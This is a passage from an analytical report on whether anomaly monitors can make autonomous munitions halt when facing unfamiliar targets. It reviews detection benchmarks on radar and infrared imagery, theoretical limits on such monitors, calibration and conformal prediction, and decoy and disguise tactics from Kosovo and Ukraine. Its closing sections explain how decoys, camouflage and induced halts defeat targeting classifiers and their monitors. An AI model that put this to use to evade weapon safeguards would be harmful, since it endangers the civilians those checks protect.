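| Training pictures | AUROC | Known vehicles judged correctly | Unknown vehicles caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,784 | 0.93 | 98.7% | 8.7% |
| 893 | 0.92 | 98.4% | 25.6% |
| 448 | 0.91 | 85.3% | 79.6% |
| 180 | 0.85 | 1.9% | 100% |
| 90 | 0.80 | 0.7% | 100% |

The detector had its best AUROC with the most training data, but it missed more than nine in ten unknown vehicles. With the least data, it would have halted almost every engagement. The FPR95 in the first row was 34 per cent, so under either version a better threshold would have caught at least 66 per cent of the unknown vehicles. But that figure comes from the test data, and a munition's designers have to set the threshold before they know what the munition will encounter. They could set it using pictures of known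 vehicles held back from training, which would at least give a fairer estimate of false halts.

*Cross-Receiver Open-Set Radio Frequency Fingerprinting via Structure-First Adaptation* (2026), a study of radio signals, reports the benchmark rate separately from the rate at a threshold fixed in advance. *SmoothOperator* (2026) uses another measure that would suit a weapon, the share of known inputs that a system both accepts and labels correctly when it lets through only 5 per cent of unknown ones. This measure also penalises a system that accepts a tank but calls it a launcher.

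These figures don't measure how often a flag is right, which depends on how rare unfamiliar inputs are. Suppose 10 vehicles in 1,000 are unfamiliar, and the detector flags 66 per cent of them and 5 per cent of the rest. It will flag about seven unfamiliar vehicles and 50 familiar ones. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) recommends precision–recall curves for such cases, because precision is the share of flags that are right.

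### Tests on radar pictures

Most OOD research uses photographs, and *FOODER* (2025) notes that only a few studies use radar. Rainey and colleagues trained networks on simulated radar pictures of ten MSTAR vehicles, not all of them the same as Lee and Kim's ten, with heavy noise added to help the networks cope with real pictures. They then applied the nearest-neighbour method with a threshold meant to flag 1 per cent of inputs like the training data. These are the ranges for the four networks they examined most closely:

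| Test pictures | Share flagged |
|---|---|
| Noisy simulated pictures, like the training data | 1.3–1.6% |
| Simulated pictures without the noise | 48–92% |
| Real radar pictures from similar angles | 16–32% |
| Real radar pictures from a much steeper angle | 82–96% |
| Photographs of small objects | 100% |
| Random noise | 100% |

The detector flagged every input unrelated to vehicles. Random noise is also an extreme sensor artefact, so such a monitor should notice a camera that has failed completely, but the test does not cover one that is slightly blurred. The networks disagreed most about simulated images without noise, even though they had all learned from the same data.

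This experiment had no unknown vehicles. To include them, researchers usually train on some classes from a collection and hold back the rest for the test, as *OpenOOD* (2022) describes. The result can depend heavily on which classes they hold back. When Lee and Kim swapped the known and unknown vehicles, using about 450 training pictures each time, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance fell from 0.91 to 0.45, slightly worse than guessing. The nearest-neighbour method fell from 0.88 to 0.63. Their own method, which compares each input with examples of each known class, raised the Mahalanobis result after the swap to only 0.63. An army that tests its detector on five unknown vehicles therefore learns little about how the detector will handle others.

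These networks may also rely on the ground around a vehicle to identify it. In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) blacked out the vehicle in every MSTAR picture, leaving a frame of ground 16 pixels wide. A network trained on these frames still named the missing vehicle 73 per cent of the time, against 10 per cent for guessing. Shaya found the same problem in the larger collection that *ATRNet-STAR* (2025) introduced, which covers 40 civilian vehicles in several scenes. In scenes outside its training data, the network's accuracy was 23 per cent with the full picture and 31 per cent with only the vehicle visible.

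Shaya did not test OOD detectors, but the finding matters for any that use the network's features. If those features largely describe the ground, a detector may flag a known tank in a new field and miss an unknown vehicle in a familiar one. The MSTAR results for unknown vehicles may also depend partly on the ground around the vehicles.

### A trigger based on viewing angle

Shaya also tested a network whose training data lacked some vehicles at a particular viewing angle. Thirty of the 40 classes had training pictures from 15 and 60 degrees above the horizon, and the other ten only from 15 degrees. At 60 degrees the network recognised those ten only 9 per cent of the time and labelled 89.5 per cent of their pictures as one of the other 30 classes. When no class had training pictures from 60 degrees, its accuracy was higher, at 22 per cent. Apparently the network had learned to treat the steep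 angle as a sign of those 30 classes.

Shaya describes such mistakes as confident, although the published results count only labels and don't include confidence scores. The remedy doesn't require these scores. The system always knows the viewing angle, so it can compare that angle with those in the training pictures for each class the object might belong to. Shaya proposes passing the decision to a human analyst when the gap is large, but a munition could halt instead. Accuracy fell by 15 to 20 percentage points for every 15 degrees of gap, which gives designers a basis for choosing the limit. This trigger needs little computation and is hard to fool, but it covers only known vehicles seen from new angles.

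### Infrared pictures at longer range

Safaei, VS and colleagues (2022), in *Open-Set Automatic Target Recognition*, ran tests on infrared images of eight vehicle types, including a pickup truck and a T-72. They repeatedly chose five types at random as known and treated the other three as unknown. The softmax score separated known from unknown types with an AUROC of 0.94 at 1,000 metres and 0.95 at 2,000, but 0.86 at 3,000, where the vehicles take up fewer pixels.

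The researchers then added a separate yes-or-no classifier for each known type. If the main classifier labelled a vehicle "T-72", the T-72 classifier had to confirm it. This raised the AUROC to 0.96 at 1,000 metres and 0.88 at 3,000 metres, though the 3,000-metre figure varied widely between runs. With all ranges combined, the system chose correctly between the five known types and "unknown" 86 per cent of the time, compared with 78 per cent for the softmax score.

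These figures do not measure how well a system finds the vehicle, because the researchers cropped each picture around the vehicle's recorded position. *FindMeIfYouCan* (2025) warns that AUROC and FPR95 cannot show when a detector has ignored an unfamiliar object. A munition will not target a van that its detector has ignored. But if it is forbidden to attack when civilian vehicles are within 150 metres, it will also miss that reason to halt.

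### When the unfamiliar object looks familiar

Detection in photographs also gets worse as unfamiliar images become more like the training data. The plankton study found that the Mahalanobis distance made almost no errors on pictures unrelated to sea life. *MahaVar* (2026) reports that, in a benchmark of everyday photographs, an improved version of the method failed to flag 57 per cent of texture pictures at the usual threshold, and 82 per cent of pictures from a data set closer to the training data.

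Li and colleagues trained a small network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. Mahalanobis distance separated the dogs from the trained classes with an AUROC of only 0.54, where 0.5 is chance. Training had not required the network to distinguish cats from dogs, so its features for the two overlapped. A classifier trained on launchers, tanks and buses may likewise have no features that separate a launcher from a crane lorry.

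Designers can add examples of other objects to the training data under a label such as "anything else". Li and colleagues tried this with a network trained to recognise keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as the other objects. The network rejected bottles and cans but failed to reject hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines than to cups. For a munition, the extra class should therefore contain the vehicles most likely to be mistaken for targets, such as farm machinery and lorries with long loads.

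A related technique trains the classifier to be uncertain about such examples. In tests by Li and colleagues, it improved the detection of most new classes but cut accuracy on known classes under new conditions by over 10 per cent. A classifier trained this way can therefore protect a tractor better but recognise a tank in snow less reliably.

More specialised checks can help when unknown objects closely resemble known classes. *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns* (2026) tested a method on unknown aircraft and birds that the softmax score had accepted with high confidence. The method rejected 375 of the 388 aircraft but only 189 of the 281 birds.

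### Have large pretrained models changed this?

Models trained on huge collections of captioned pictures have considerably improved out-of-distribution detection in photographs. *Open Horizons* (2025) compared pretrained networks without further training. ResNet-50, an older design, had an AUROC of 0.48 with the Mahalanobis distance and 0.53 with nearest neighbours. CLIP, which was trained on captioned pictures, reached 0.88 with both, but its FPR95 was between 38 and 52 per cent, depending on the method.

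Li and colleagues found that further scaling improves performance on similar-looking classes only slowly. To find the limit, they trained a detector with access to both familiar and unfamiliar images, which no real monitor would have. Even with features from DINOv2, one of the largest models, the detector's AUROC was more than 5 points short of perfect on a difficult test. Ordinary methods did worse, partly because they cannot identify in advance which features will matter for an unfamiliar object.

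The evidence for pretrained features is weaker on radar images than on photographs. Shaya found that SARATR-X, a model pretrained on about 180,000 radar images, matched an ordinary network on MSTAR. But when the vehicle was missing from the image, SARATR-X still identified it from the ground alone 79 per cent of the time, compared with 73 per cent for the ordinary network. Its accuracy in new scenes was only 17 per cent. Both networks did badly in new scenes, though their ranking there may depend on training, since the new-scene collection's own benchmark put SARATR-X slightly ahead. In Shaya's early tests, the unmodified features of CLIP and of a radar version of CLIP also performed well below fine-tuned networks on MSTAR. These tests measured recognition, so pretrained features might still make a better monitor, but the gains on photographs are not a reason to assume so.

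### Unfamiliar does not mean wrong

A commander mainly wants to know whether the munition is about to attack the wrong object, whereas out-of-distribution (OOD) scores measure how much an image differs from the training data. Rainey and colleagues tested how the two relate by comparing their networks' accuracy on flagged and unflagged images.

| Pictures and network | Share flagged | Correct when not flagged | Correct when flagged |
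|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated without noise, network B | 92% | 83.2% | 91.7% |
| Real, similar angle, network A | 30% | 76.3% | 52.2% |
| Real, similar angle, network D | 32% | 91.7% | 77.8% |
| Real, steep angle, network D | 96% | 100% (5 pictures) | 79.8% |

In the first row, halting on every flag would discard 92 per cent of the pictures and keep the ones the network handled worse. Rainey and colleagues conclude that OOD detection cannot replace a measure of performance. That is fair as a general rule, but on real pictures from similar angles, all four networks were wrong more often on flagged pictures, so the score contains some information about errors, at least in those conditions.

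Li and colleagues also object that scores based on the classifier's outputs conflate uncertainty about the label with unfamiliarity. The label for a picture of a launcher parked beside a lorry can be uncertain even if the training data contains many such scenes. In their tests, these scores barely separated familiar photographs that fitted several labels from photographs of new classes, with an AUROC of about 0.6.

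Selective prediction estimates how likely an answer is to be wrong, rather than how unfamiliar the input is, and the system answers only when that estimate is low enough. Engineers can test the estimate with an accuracy–rejection curve. As *Quantification of Credal Uncertainty* (2026) explains, they sort the inputs by uncertainty, discard the most uncertain and measure accuracy on the rest. If the estimate is useful, accuracy should rise as they discard more. *Uncertainty Quantification in Pairwise Difference Learning for Classification* (2026) adds that random scores would leave the curve nearly flat.

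The results for network A give one point on such a curve. It labelled 928 of 1,345 real pictures correctly and 417 wrongly. The nearest-neighbour method flagged 406 pictures, of which 194 were errors and 212 were correct. Discarding 406 pictures at random would have removed about 126 errors, so the method beat chance. A perfect estimate of error would have discarded 406 errors and left an accuracy of

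928 / 939 ≈ 98.8 per cent

instead of the actual 76.3 per cent.

Selective prediction works better for the snow-covered tank. If tests show that the classifier is reliable in snow, the munition can continue even though the picture is unusual. But those tests need labelled pictures from the new conditions, and none exist for an unforeseen object like the tractor. Using the softmax probability to estimate error does not solve this, since the classifier gave the tractor a probability of 0.99997.

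Engineers have reason to give a weapon both an estimate of error for the conditions they have tested and an out-of-distribution (OOD) score for everything else. The OOD score may flag a vehicle that the error estimate passes. That vehicle could be a tractor, or a tank in the first snow of the year, and the weapon may be unable to tell which. Unless its engineers have tested it in snow, it should halt the engagement in both cases.

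## Can a learned system judge its own competence?

Before a munition attacks a tank in the first snow of the year, its monitor has to estimate whether the classifier still works, using the same images the classifier receives. Several mathematical results show that no such estimate can catch every case in which the classifier has become dangerous. However, these results rest on assumptions, some of which designers can avoid.

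### The same tank in both armies

Russia and Ukraine both use the T-72 tank. Suppose Ukrainian engineers prepare a munition for a sector where every T-72 is Russian, so its rule is to attack any T-72. Then a Ukrainian brigade with T-72s moves in. Its tanks look the same in the munition's pictures, but the munition should not attack them. Painted markings help only if the camera can see them, and mud can hide them.

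The general argument has three premises:

1. The monitor receives only the weapon's inputs, such as pictures.
2. Engineers fitted the monitor to a finite sample of past inputs.
3. Two different situations can produce the same inputs and have different right answers.

It follows that no monitor of inputs alone can guarantee to detect every harmful change, unless it halts every time. Suppose it halts on a particular picture of a T-72 with probability h. If the tank is Ukrainian, the monitor misses the anomaly with probability 1 − h. If the tank is Russian, it causes a false halt with probability h. The two error rates add up to

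(1 − h) + h = 1

however sophisticated the monitor is, and a coin toss does equally well.

Even unlimited pictures of T-72s would not distinguish two armies that both use them, so the finite sample makes no difference in this case. The finite sample matters when the inputs differ. A crane lorry looks different from a missile launcher, but a system cannot learn whether that difference is important from training pictures that include no crane lorries.

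Tian (2024), in *Lecture 2*, a set of statistics course notes, gives an upper limit on a classifier's error in new conditions. The limit includes one term for covariate shift, the change in the mix of inputs, and another for posterior drift, the change in the right answers for the same inputs. When Ukrainian T-72s replace Russian ones, covariate shift is zero and posterior drift is as large as it can be. A munition can estimate covariate shift from the pictures it takes in flight, but those pictures contain no information about posterior drift.

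### What the proofs show

*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) studies programs that learn from labelled examples in one setting and must then work in another, where they receive only unlabelled examples. One of its constructions uses points on a line. Suppose the training data contain the odd-numbered points, all labelled "not a target", and only even-numbered points occur in use. Either every even point is a target or none is, and the program receives the same data in both cases. Whatever it answers for the even points, its error rates in the two cases add up to 100 per cent, so in one of them it is wrong at least half the time.

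The correct answer for each point in this example stays the same. The result therefore applies beyond the T-72 case, and would hold even if the two armies never used the same model of tank.

Ben-David and colleagues also identify two conditions that are together enough for success, though neither is enough alone. The first is that the mix of inputs is similar in both settings, by a particular measure. The second is that some simple classifier works well in both. A munition could check the first from unlabelled pictures, but checking the second requires labels from the new setting.

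Retraining in flight to suit the new pictures does not solve this. Ben-David and colleagues describe two tasks that are indistinguishable in the available data. Giving more weight to the training examples that resemble the new inputs cuts the error from 100 per cent to almost zero in one task, but raises it from zero to almost 100 per cent in the other.

These theorems concern classifiers. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) asked the corresponding question about monitors that detect unfamiliar inputs. They call detection learnable if some method approaches the lowest achievable error as the training data grow, for every combination of familiar and unfamiliar inputs that might arise. Their extended version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), proves that this is impossible if every combination is allowed, because familiar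 and unfamiliar inputs can then overlap.

Ruling out overlap is not always enough. For simple fully connected networks, Fang and colleagues show that detection then becomes learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital pictures technically meet that condition. But a picture of 64 by 64 pixels with 256 shades of grey can take

256⁴⁰⁹⁶ ≈ 10⁹⁸⁶⁴

different forms, so the result is little comfort to an engineer with ten thousand training pictures. Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect one detector to work everywhere.

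Another kind of monitor uses a generative model to estimate how probable a picture is given the training data. Lily Zhang, Mark Goldstein and Rajesh Ranganath proved in 2021 that no method, including this one, can guarantee to detect unfamiliar inputs better than chance without an assumption about which ones can occur. This is because any useful monitor accepts some inputs, and the unfamiliar ones might all be among them.

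*Out-of-distribution Detection via Frequency-regularized Generative Models* (2022) reports how well a model trained on small pictures of clothing separated them from other pictures. The table gives AUROCs for two methods.

| Unfamiliar pictures | Probability alone | Probability corrected for complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.165 | 0.932 |
| Photographs of scenes | 1.000 | 0.508 |
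| Random noise | 1.000 | 0.490 |

The model usually rated digits as more probable than the clothing images it was trained on. Correcting for image complexity fixed this error for digits, but detection of scenes and noise stayed at about chance. The paper's own method, the third tested, scored at least 0.887 on all eight collections. One monitor can therefore handle a varied set of known test inputs, but the proof concerns inputs that nobody thought to include.

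High confidence is a separate problem. In 2019 Matthias Hein and colleagues studied networks built from ReLU units, a very common design in which each unit outputs zero or a straight-line function of its input. Far enough from the training data in any fixed direction, the network's raw outputs all follow straight lines. Suppose the launcher output rises by 0.3 per unit of distance and the lorry output by 0.1. After 10 units the gap is 2, and after 50 it is 10, so the launcher's softmax score climbs from

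1 / (1 + e⁻²) ≈ 0.88 to 1 / (1 + e⁻¹⁰) ≈ 0.99995.

The network therefore approaches complete certainty as the input becomes more extreme in almost any direction, so its score won't reliably fall as inputs get stranger. The theorem does not imply that every strange picture gets a high score, because pixels have a maximum brightness and a camera can't produce arbitrarily distant inputs.

### Two accuracies from one set of pictures

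Instead of a warning about each target, a commander might ask only for the munitions' overall accuracy in a new area. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves that this cannot be determined from unlabelled pictures either, unless some assumption about how the new area differs from the training data is strong enough to determine the correct labels.

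Here is an invented case. In testing, half the vehicles are launchers and half are buses. From above, 90 per cent of the launchers and 30 per cent of the buses look long, and the munition attacks anything long. It is right about 80 per cent of all vehicles, and 75 per cent of the vehicles it attacks are launchers. In a new area, only 36 per cent of vehicles look long. There are at least two explanations:

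| | A long vehicle is as likely to be a launcher as before | Launchers and buses look as they did before, but launchers are rarer |
|---|---|---|
| Launchers among all vehicles | 35% | 10% |
| Vehicles judged correctly | 83% | 72% |
| Launchers among vehicles attacked | 75% | 25% |

The pictures fit both explanations equally well. Under one, the munition is slightly more accurate than in its tests, and under the other, three-quarters of its attacks hit buses. Someone would have to count real launchers to find out which is true.

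### Confidence in new conditions

A classifier is calibrated if its scores match how often it is right, so that about 90 per cent of the pictures it scores 0.9 are labelled correctly. Engineers can often achieve this on test data by temperature scaling, which divides the raw outputs by a constant before converting them into scores. Because they choose the constant using existing data, the scores may not be calibrated on new data.

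Yaniv Ovadia and colleagues showed the effect in 2019 by adding increasing amounts of noise, blur and other damage to photographs. As the damage increased, accuracy fell and confidence scores became a less reliable guide to accuracy. Temperature scaling worked well on clean photographs but poorly on badly damaged ones. Ensembles performed best on damaged photographs, though they also got worse as the damage increased.

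Newer models have reduced this problem but not eliminated it. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025), Mélanie Roschewitz and colleagues compared calibration methods on eight image tasks. Classifiers built on large pretrained models were consistently better calibrated than ones trained from scratch, and ensembles still helped. However, methods that improved calibration in new conditions often made it worse in familiar ones.

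The best-known military example is an experimental US Air Force program that was 90 per cent confident but "accurate maybe about 25 percent of the time", according to Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior Air Force intelligence officer. Simpson said the program first received data from a sensor looking for one surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle, then from another sensor looking for several missiles from almost straight above. He blamed the training data for the low accuracy. The example comes from a single article, Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, which Air & Space Forces Magazine (2021) picked up that December.

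The account is credible, since a senior officer had little reason to invent an embarrassing result. But the article cites no test report and does not give the number of pictures. "Confident" could mean an average score of 0.9 or a high score on 90 per cent of pictures. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so nobody can tell which change lowered the program's accuracy. Military Times later wrote that the program scored 25 per cent "in real conditions", which goes beyond what Defense One reported.

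Military Times also gives figures for Maven, the Pentagon's program for recognising objects in drone footage and other imagery. Maven identifies about 60 per cent of objects correctly, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts, and falls below 30 per cent in conditions such as bad weather. Without Maven's confidence scores, these figures are not evidence that it was overconfident.

A learned system's confidence often falls along with its accuracy. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a US policy group, therefore overgeneralizes in a 2026 paper when it says that a targeting algorithm trained in one environment will produce confident and wrong outputs in another, and that neither the operator nor the system can flag them in real time.

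Garg and colleagues used that tendency to predict a classifier's accuracy on new pictures. They pick a confidence threshold so that the share of test pictures scoring above it equals the classifier's accuracy on them. If the classifier is right on 90 per cent of test pictures and 90 per cent score above 0.7, the threshold is 0.7. If only 60 per cent of new pictures then score above 0.7, the predicted accuracy is 60 per cent. In their experiments, the method predicted accuracy two to four times more precisely than earlier methods across many kinds of change. They also proved that it must fail on some others. It would probably have failed on the Air Force program, since scores that stay high produce a high prediction.

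### The promise of conformal prediction

Unlike calibration, conformal prediction seems to offer a guaranteed error rate for any classifier, however bad its scores. Suppose engineers set aside 99 pictures of buses that were not used in training, and let the munition attack a vehicle only if the vehicle's launcher score is higher than the score of every one of those buses. If a new bus comes at random from the same source, each of the 100 buses is equally likely to have the highest score, so the chance that the munition attacks the new one is at most 1 in 100.

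The proof assumes that the 100 buses are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order would not change the probability of any result, but it requires no theory of how the network behaves. The guarantee lapses if one bus is covered in snow and the other 99 are dry, and it never covers other vehicles, such as combine harvesters. Even in good conditions it holds only on average, so the munition could attack every bus with a roof rack as long as such buses are rare enough.

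Statisticians have recovered parts of the guarantee for changing conditions. Ryan Tibshirani and colleagues showed in 2019 how to reweight the stored pictures when the mix of inputs changes in a known way. Suppose 80 of 100 stored buses are dry and 20 are snowy, but in use the proportions are reversed. Each dry picture then gets a weight of 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25 and each snowy one a weight of 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. A common formula for the effective sample size gives

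(80 × 0.25 + 20 × 4)² / (80 × 0.25² + 20 × 4²) ≈ 31

so the 100 pictures are worth about 31. If the engineers stored no snowy buses, there is nothing to reweight.

Rina Foygel Barber and colleagues later proved a limit on how much a departure from exchangeability can weaken the guarantee. In a simple case, if the change alters the probability of any event by at most 5 percentage points, an error rate of 1 per cent can rise to no more than 6 per cent. The engineers still have to know that the change is that small, and they may not be able to tell from the pictures.

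Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès published another method in 2021. It adjusts the threshold after each error or success, which keeps the long-run error rate near its target however the data change. However, it needs the right answer after each decision, and a munition that strikes once never gets one. A fleet of munitions might get the answers from pictures taken after the strikes, but any mistaken strikes would already have hit someone.

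### Restricting the possible changes

One reply to the impossibility argument is that it covers too many possible worlds. If engineers can rule out every pair of situations that give the system the same inputs but have opposite right answers, the third premise no longer holds and detection can become possible.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, work out which restrictions are enough to make detection learnable. One is a minimum gap, τ, between familiar and unfamiliar inputs; it is not enough that the two never coincide. With this gap, a system can accept an input only if it lies within τ of a training example, because nothing unfamiliar can be that close. This is nearly the nearest-neighbour score already in use. Detection is also learnable if the probability of either kind of input varies smoothly from place to place,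 as a bell curve does.

The amount of data needed grows exponentially with the number of features. If familiar inputs fill a range ten times as wide as the gap in every feature, covering it takes roughly 10 examples with one feature, 1,000 with three and 10²⁰ with 20. Real pictures don't fill their range so evenly, and Garov and Chaudhuri think structure of this kind may explain why practical detectors do better than the theory suggests.

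Restricting the features a detector uses can also make it better at recognizing one kind of unfamiliar input but worse at recognizing others. Li and colleagues raised the Mahalanobis distance's AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average by keeping only the features most useful against a particular set of unfamiliar pictures. In their example, features chosen for one set made the detector significantly worse on two others.

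An army can enforce some restrictions instead of assuming them. If commanders keep all friendly T-72s out of a sector, any T-72 there is Russian, and the munition needs only a reliable position fix. This fails if a friendly tank crew gets lost and enters the sector. Restrictions on the enemy's behaviour are even less reliable because the enemy has not agreed to follow them.

### Evidence from outside the classifier

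A monitor can use information beyond the images the classifier receives. In the Air Force program, for example, whoever connected the second sensor knew that it was a different sensor pointing almost straight down. The viewing-angle check that Shaya proposed would probably have caught the change without using the program's confidence.

Some checks are based on physics and need no training sample, so they also don't depend on the second premise. Hodge and colleagues mention software that expects a temperature in Celsius and receives it in Fahrenheit. On a 30 °C day the reading would be 86, and no weather on Earth reaches 86 °C, so a fixed limit catches the fault. Similarly, an object labelled as a bus but tracked at 300 kilometres per hour is a sign that the label or the track is wrong.

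Radio reports can show which army owns a T-72, although physical measurements cannot. Suppose 100 Ukrainian tanks are in the sector and 90 are transmitting their positions. The monitor can forbid attacks near any of those 90, but the original argument still holds for the other ten. Jamming or a broken transmitter would increase the number of unreported tanks.

In principle, the same argument can always be made at a higher level, about two situations that match in every picture, radio report and physical measurement. But several separate things would have to go wrong together, and how unlikely that is depends on whether they share a cause, as with any common-mode failure. This reply seems the strongest for a weapon in flight because it adds information, while the others mostly add assumptions.

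### Asking people to label a sample

Ben-David and colleagues proved their theorems for learners with no labelled examples from the new setting. Supplying some means that condition no longer holds and, again, gives the monitor more than inputs alone. To get such examples, munitions could send back a random selection of pictures, and analysts could mark which ones the classifier got right.

A few labelled pictures can reveal a large failure. If a program has a stated accuracy of 90 per cent but is actually right 25 per cent of the time, the chance that it gets eight or more of ten random pictures right is about 0.04 per cent. Detecting a fall from 90 to 88 per cent would take far more labels. The pictures also have to be chosen at random, because analysts who see only those the monitor flags will never find the mistakes it makes with high confidence.

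The new labels can improve the classifier as well as test it. *A Theory of Learning from Different Domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010) shows how to choose the best balance between old and new data. The resulting upper limit on the error is never worse than the one from using only the new data or from weighting the two equally. *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David and Urner) shows that unlabelled pictures can reduce the labelling work, but that the total number of pictures required can grow without limit as the range of possible inputs grows.

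The main obstacle to human review of a weapon's decisions is time. An analyst who finds a problem can ground munitions that haven't launched, but can't intervene once one is in a 20-second dive with its link jammed. The analyst also needs information that the image lacks, such as a map of friendly positions. Without it, an analyst looking at the same photograph of a T-72 can't tell whose tank it is any better than the monitor can.

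### Accepting an error rate

Engineers can also accept all three premises and stop claiming certainty. The argument rules out a guarantee of detecting every harmful change, but a monitor could still catch 95 per cent of unfamiliar vehicles in a stated range of conditions. Other safety devices are imperfect too, so the proofs are no reason to prefer a munition without a monitor.

But the 95 per cent is an average over an assumed mix of vehicles. Suppose intelligence officers estimate that 2 per cent of the T-72s in a sector are Ukrainian, and a commander accepts that risk. The officers must supply this figure because it cannot be derived from any number of tank pictures. If the Ukrainian share then rises to 30 per cent, the pictures will not show the change, and the munition will keep attacking at 15 times the accepted error rate until someone sends it a new order.

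## Decoys, camouflage and enemy adaptation

An enemy who has seen the munition at work can deliberately change its inputs, whereas the Ukrainian brigade that moved into its sector was not trying to fool it. When an enemy does this, test results are a much poorer guide to how the munition will perform.

Snow causes a natural shift, whereas an opponent-chosen shift is one the enemy makes after learning how the weapon works. Russia's Black Sea Fleet probably made one at about the time Ukraine began using the Storm Shadow cruise missile, which matches infrared images against stored ones. Russia blacked out large parts of its warships with infrared-suppressing paint, according to The War Zone's *Russia Is Using Tires To Protect Its Bombers From Aerial Attack*. The site inferred the paint's purpose largely from the timing.

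The difference matters because an enemy can keep trying until something works. Suppose a monitor catches 95 per cent of unfamiliar vehicles in tests. If unfamiliar vehicles turn up by chance, it misses one in 20. But if an enemy tries 50 disguises and the results are independent, the chance that at least one gets past the monitor is

1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 92 per cent.

If the anomaly monitor misses a disguise once, it will miss it every time the enemy reuses it. To exploit this, the enemy has to find out which disguises worked, perhaps by watching what the munitions attack or by testing a captured one.

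### Fake targets, hidden targets and forced halts

An enemy can make a false target look real, make a real target look like nothing or like something protected, or make the weapon halt when it should attack. These methods affect a munition that hunts launchers in different ways:

| Enemy's method | Classifier's answer | Out-of-distribution (OOD) score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoy launcher | "Launcher", with a high score | Low | The munition attacks a fake |
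| Camouflage | Nothing found, or a low score | Often none, since there is no object to score | The munition keeps searching |
| Disguise as a bus | "Bus" | Low | The munition holds fire |
| Induced halt | "Launcher" | High, or another trigger fires | The munition halts |

A good decoy is in-distribution by design. Its builder wants it to look like the launchers in the training pictures, so the closer the copy, the lower the OOD score. Suppose an area contains ten launchers and 30 decoys, and the classifier labels 95 per cent of the launchers and 90 per cent of the decoys "launcher". The share of these labels that are right is

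9.5 / (9.5 + 27) ≈ 26 per cent

even if every label comes with a score of 0.98. Attacking a decoy wastes a munition, but it can do worse harm too. A commander may have accepted some risk to a nearby farmhouse in return for destroying a launcher, but would not have accepted it for painted wood.

A decoy has to match only the detail that the sensor can pick out. Suppose a munition begins its dive at a range of 2,000 metres, where each pixel of its camera covers 0.4 metres. A launcher 7 metres long is about 18 pixels long at that range. At 400 metres, where the abort window closes, it is about 88 pixels long. Repeating the checks during the dive could therefore expose a decoy that passed at the start. Another type of sensor may also expose it, unless the builder has copied what that sensor measures.

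Camouflage can save a bomber by hiding it from the classifier. Even if engineers improve the classifier so that it recognises the disguised bomber, the OOD monitor may still flag the image as unusual and halt the attack. They therefore have to update both components to defeat the disguise.

Forces that disguise themselves as something protected exploit the targeting rules rather than the sensors. In Kosovo, Serb forces drove civilian vehicles from village to village, and NATO's rules prohibited air strikes on such vehicles. A munition that doesn't attack a bus is working as its designers intended, even if the bus is carrying soldiers.

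An enemy can also cause a halt by creating a condition that triggers one. If the authorised limits forbid an attack with civilians nearby, a convincing false pedestrian beside the launcher is enough. Khan and Hasan added such pedestrians to camera and lidar recordings. Jamming, smoke and false navigation signals can set off the other triggers.

### The disputed tank count in Kosovo

In 1999 NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days, partly to stop its forces from attacking Albanians in Kosovo. Afterwards, NATO investigated 181 reported hits on tanks and self-propelled guns. Castle (1999), in *Doubts still linger over Nato's war evidence*, gives the results:

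| Finding | Reported hits |
|---|---|
| Wreck found on the ground | 26 |
| Confirmed by other sources | 67 |
| Duplicate report | 19 |
| Impossible to confirm | 60 |
| Decoy | 9 |

Without the duplicates, there were 162 reports. Decoys made up 6 per cent of them if none of the 60 unconfirmed reports involved a decoy, and 43 per cent if all of them did. The maximum would be higher if any of the 67 hits confirmed by other sources were on decoys. One extra source, such as cockpit video, was enough to confirm a hit, and a good decoy may look real on video too.

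Across all target types, NATO identified only 25 strikes on decoys. In *True Blue* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2000), Rebecca Grant compares this with 1,102 validated strikes, so decoys would account for about 2 per cent. Grant had worked for the US Air Force as a consultant on the campaign. The Los Angeles Times (1999) reported that many of the tanks supposedly damaged were decoys made of wood and plastic sheeting.

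The number of real tanks hit is also unclear. NATO settled on 93, including self-propelled guns, while a Serb general admitted to losing 13 tanks and *Newsweek* reported 14. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Newsweek and the 14 Tanks* (2000) explains that *Newsweek*'s figure came from a ground survey. The survey team found 14 wrecked tanks and 12 self-propelled guns, but it reached some sites three months after the strike, by which time the Serbs could have removed damaged vehicles. NATO cited tracks as evidence that tanks had been dragged away. Others doubt that many were, and Yugoslavia declared only nine fewer tanks in 2000 than in 1999 under a regional arms-control agreement, though its declarations may have been inaccurate.

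These decoys fooled human pilots, so the figures can't predict how often a decoy would fool a classifier, but they show how hard it is to measure missed anomalies. About 200 people worked on NATO's assessment for nine weeks and still could not confirm a third of the reported tank hits.

### Decoys and tyres in Ukraine

In August 2022 an unnamed Ukrainian official said that wooden copies of HIMARS, an American rocket launcher, had drawn at least ten Russian Kalibr cruise missiles within a few weeks (The Kyiv Independent, 2022, citing The Washington Post). The Ukrainian steel company Metinvest makes a decoy howitzer for less than $1,000, while the real gun costs up to $2 million. According to Euromaidan Press, the company says that Russia has destroyed hundreds of its decoys. Both the official and the company have an interest in making the decoys sound effective.

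Ukraine also protects its Patriot batteries with decoys. By May 2025 Russian officials had claimed to have destroyed at least five Patriot systems, and later that year they claimed up to five more. Ukraine had received only seven batteries by October and was still using them. *False Targets, Real Survivability*, written by two US Army officers for the Modern War Institute, attributes the discrepancy to decoys, though the officials may also have exaggerated.

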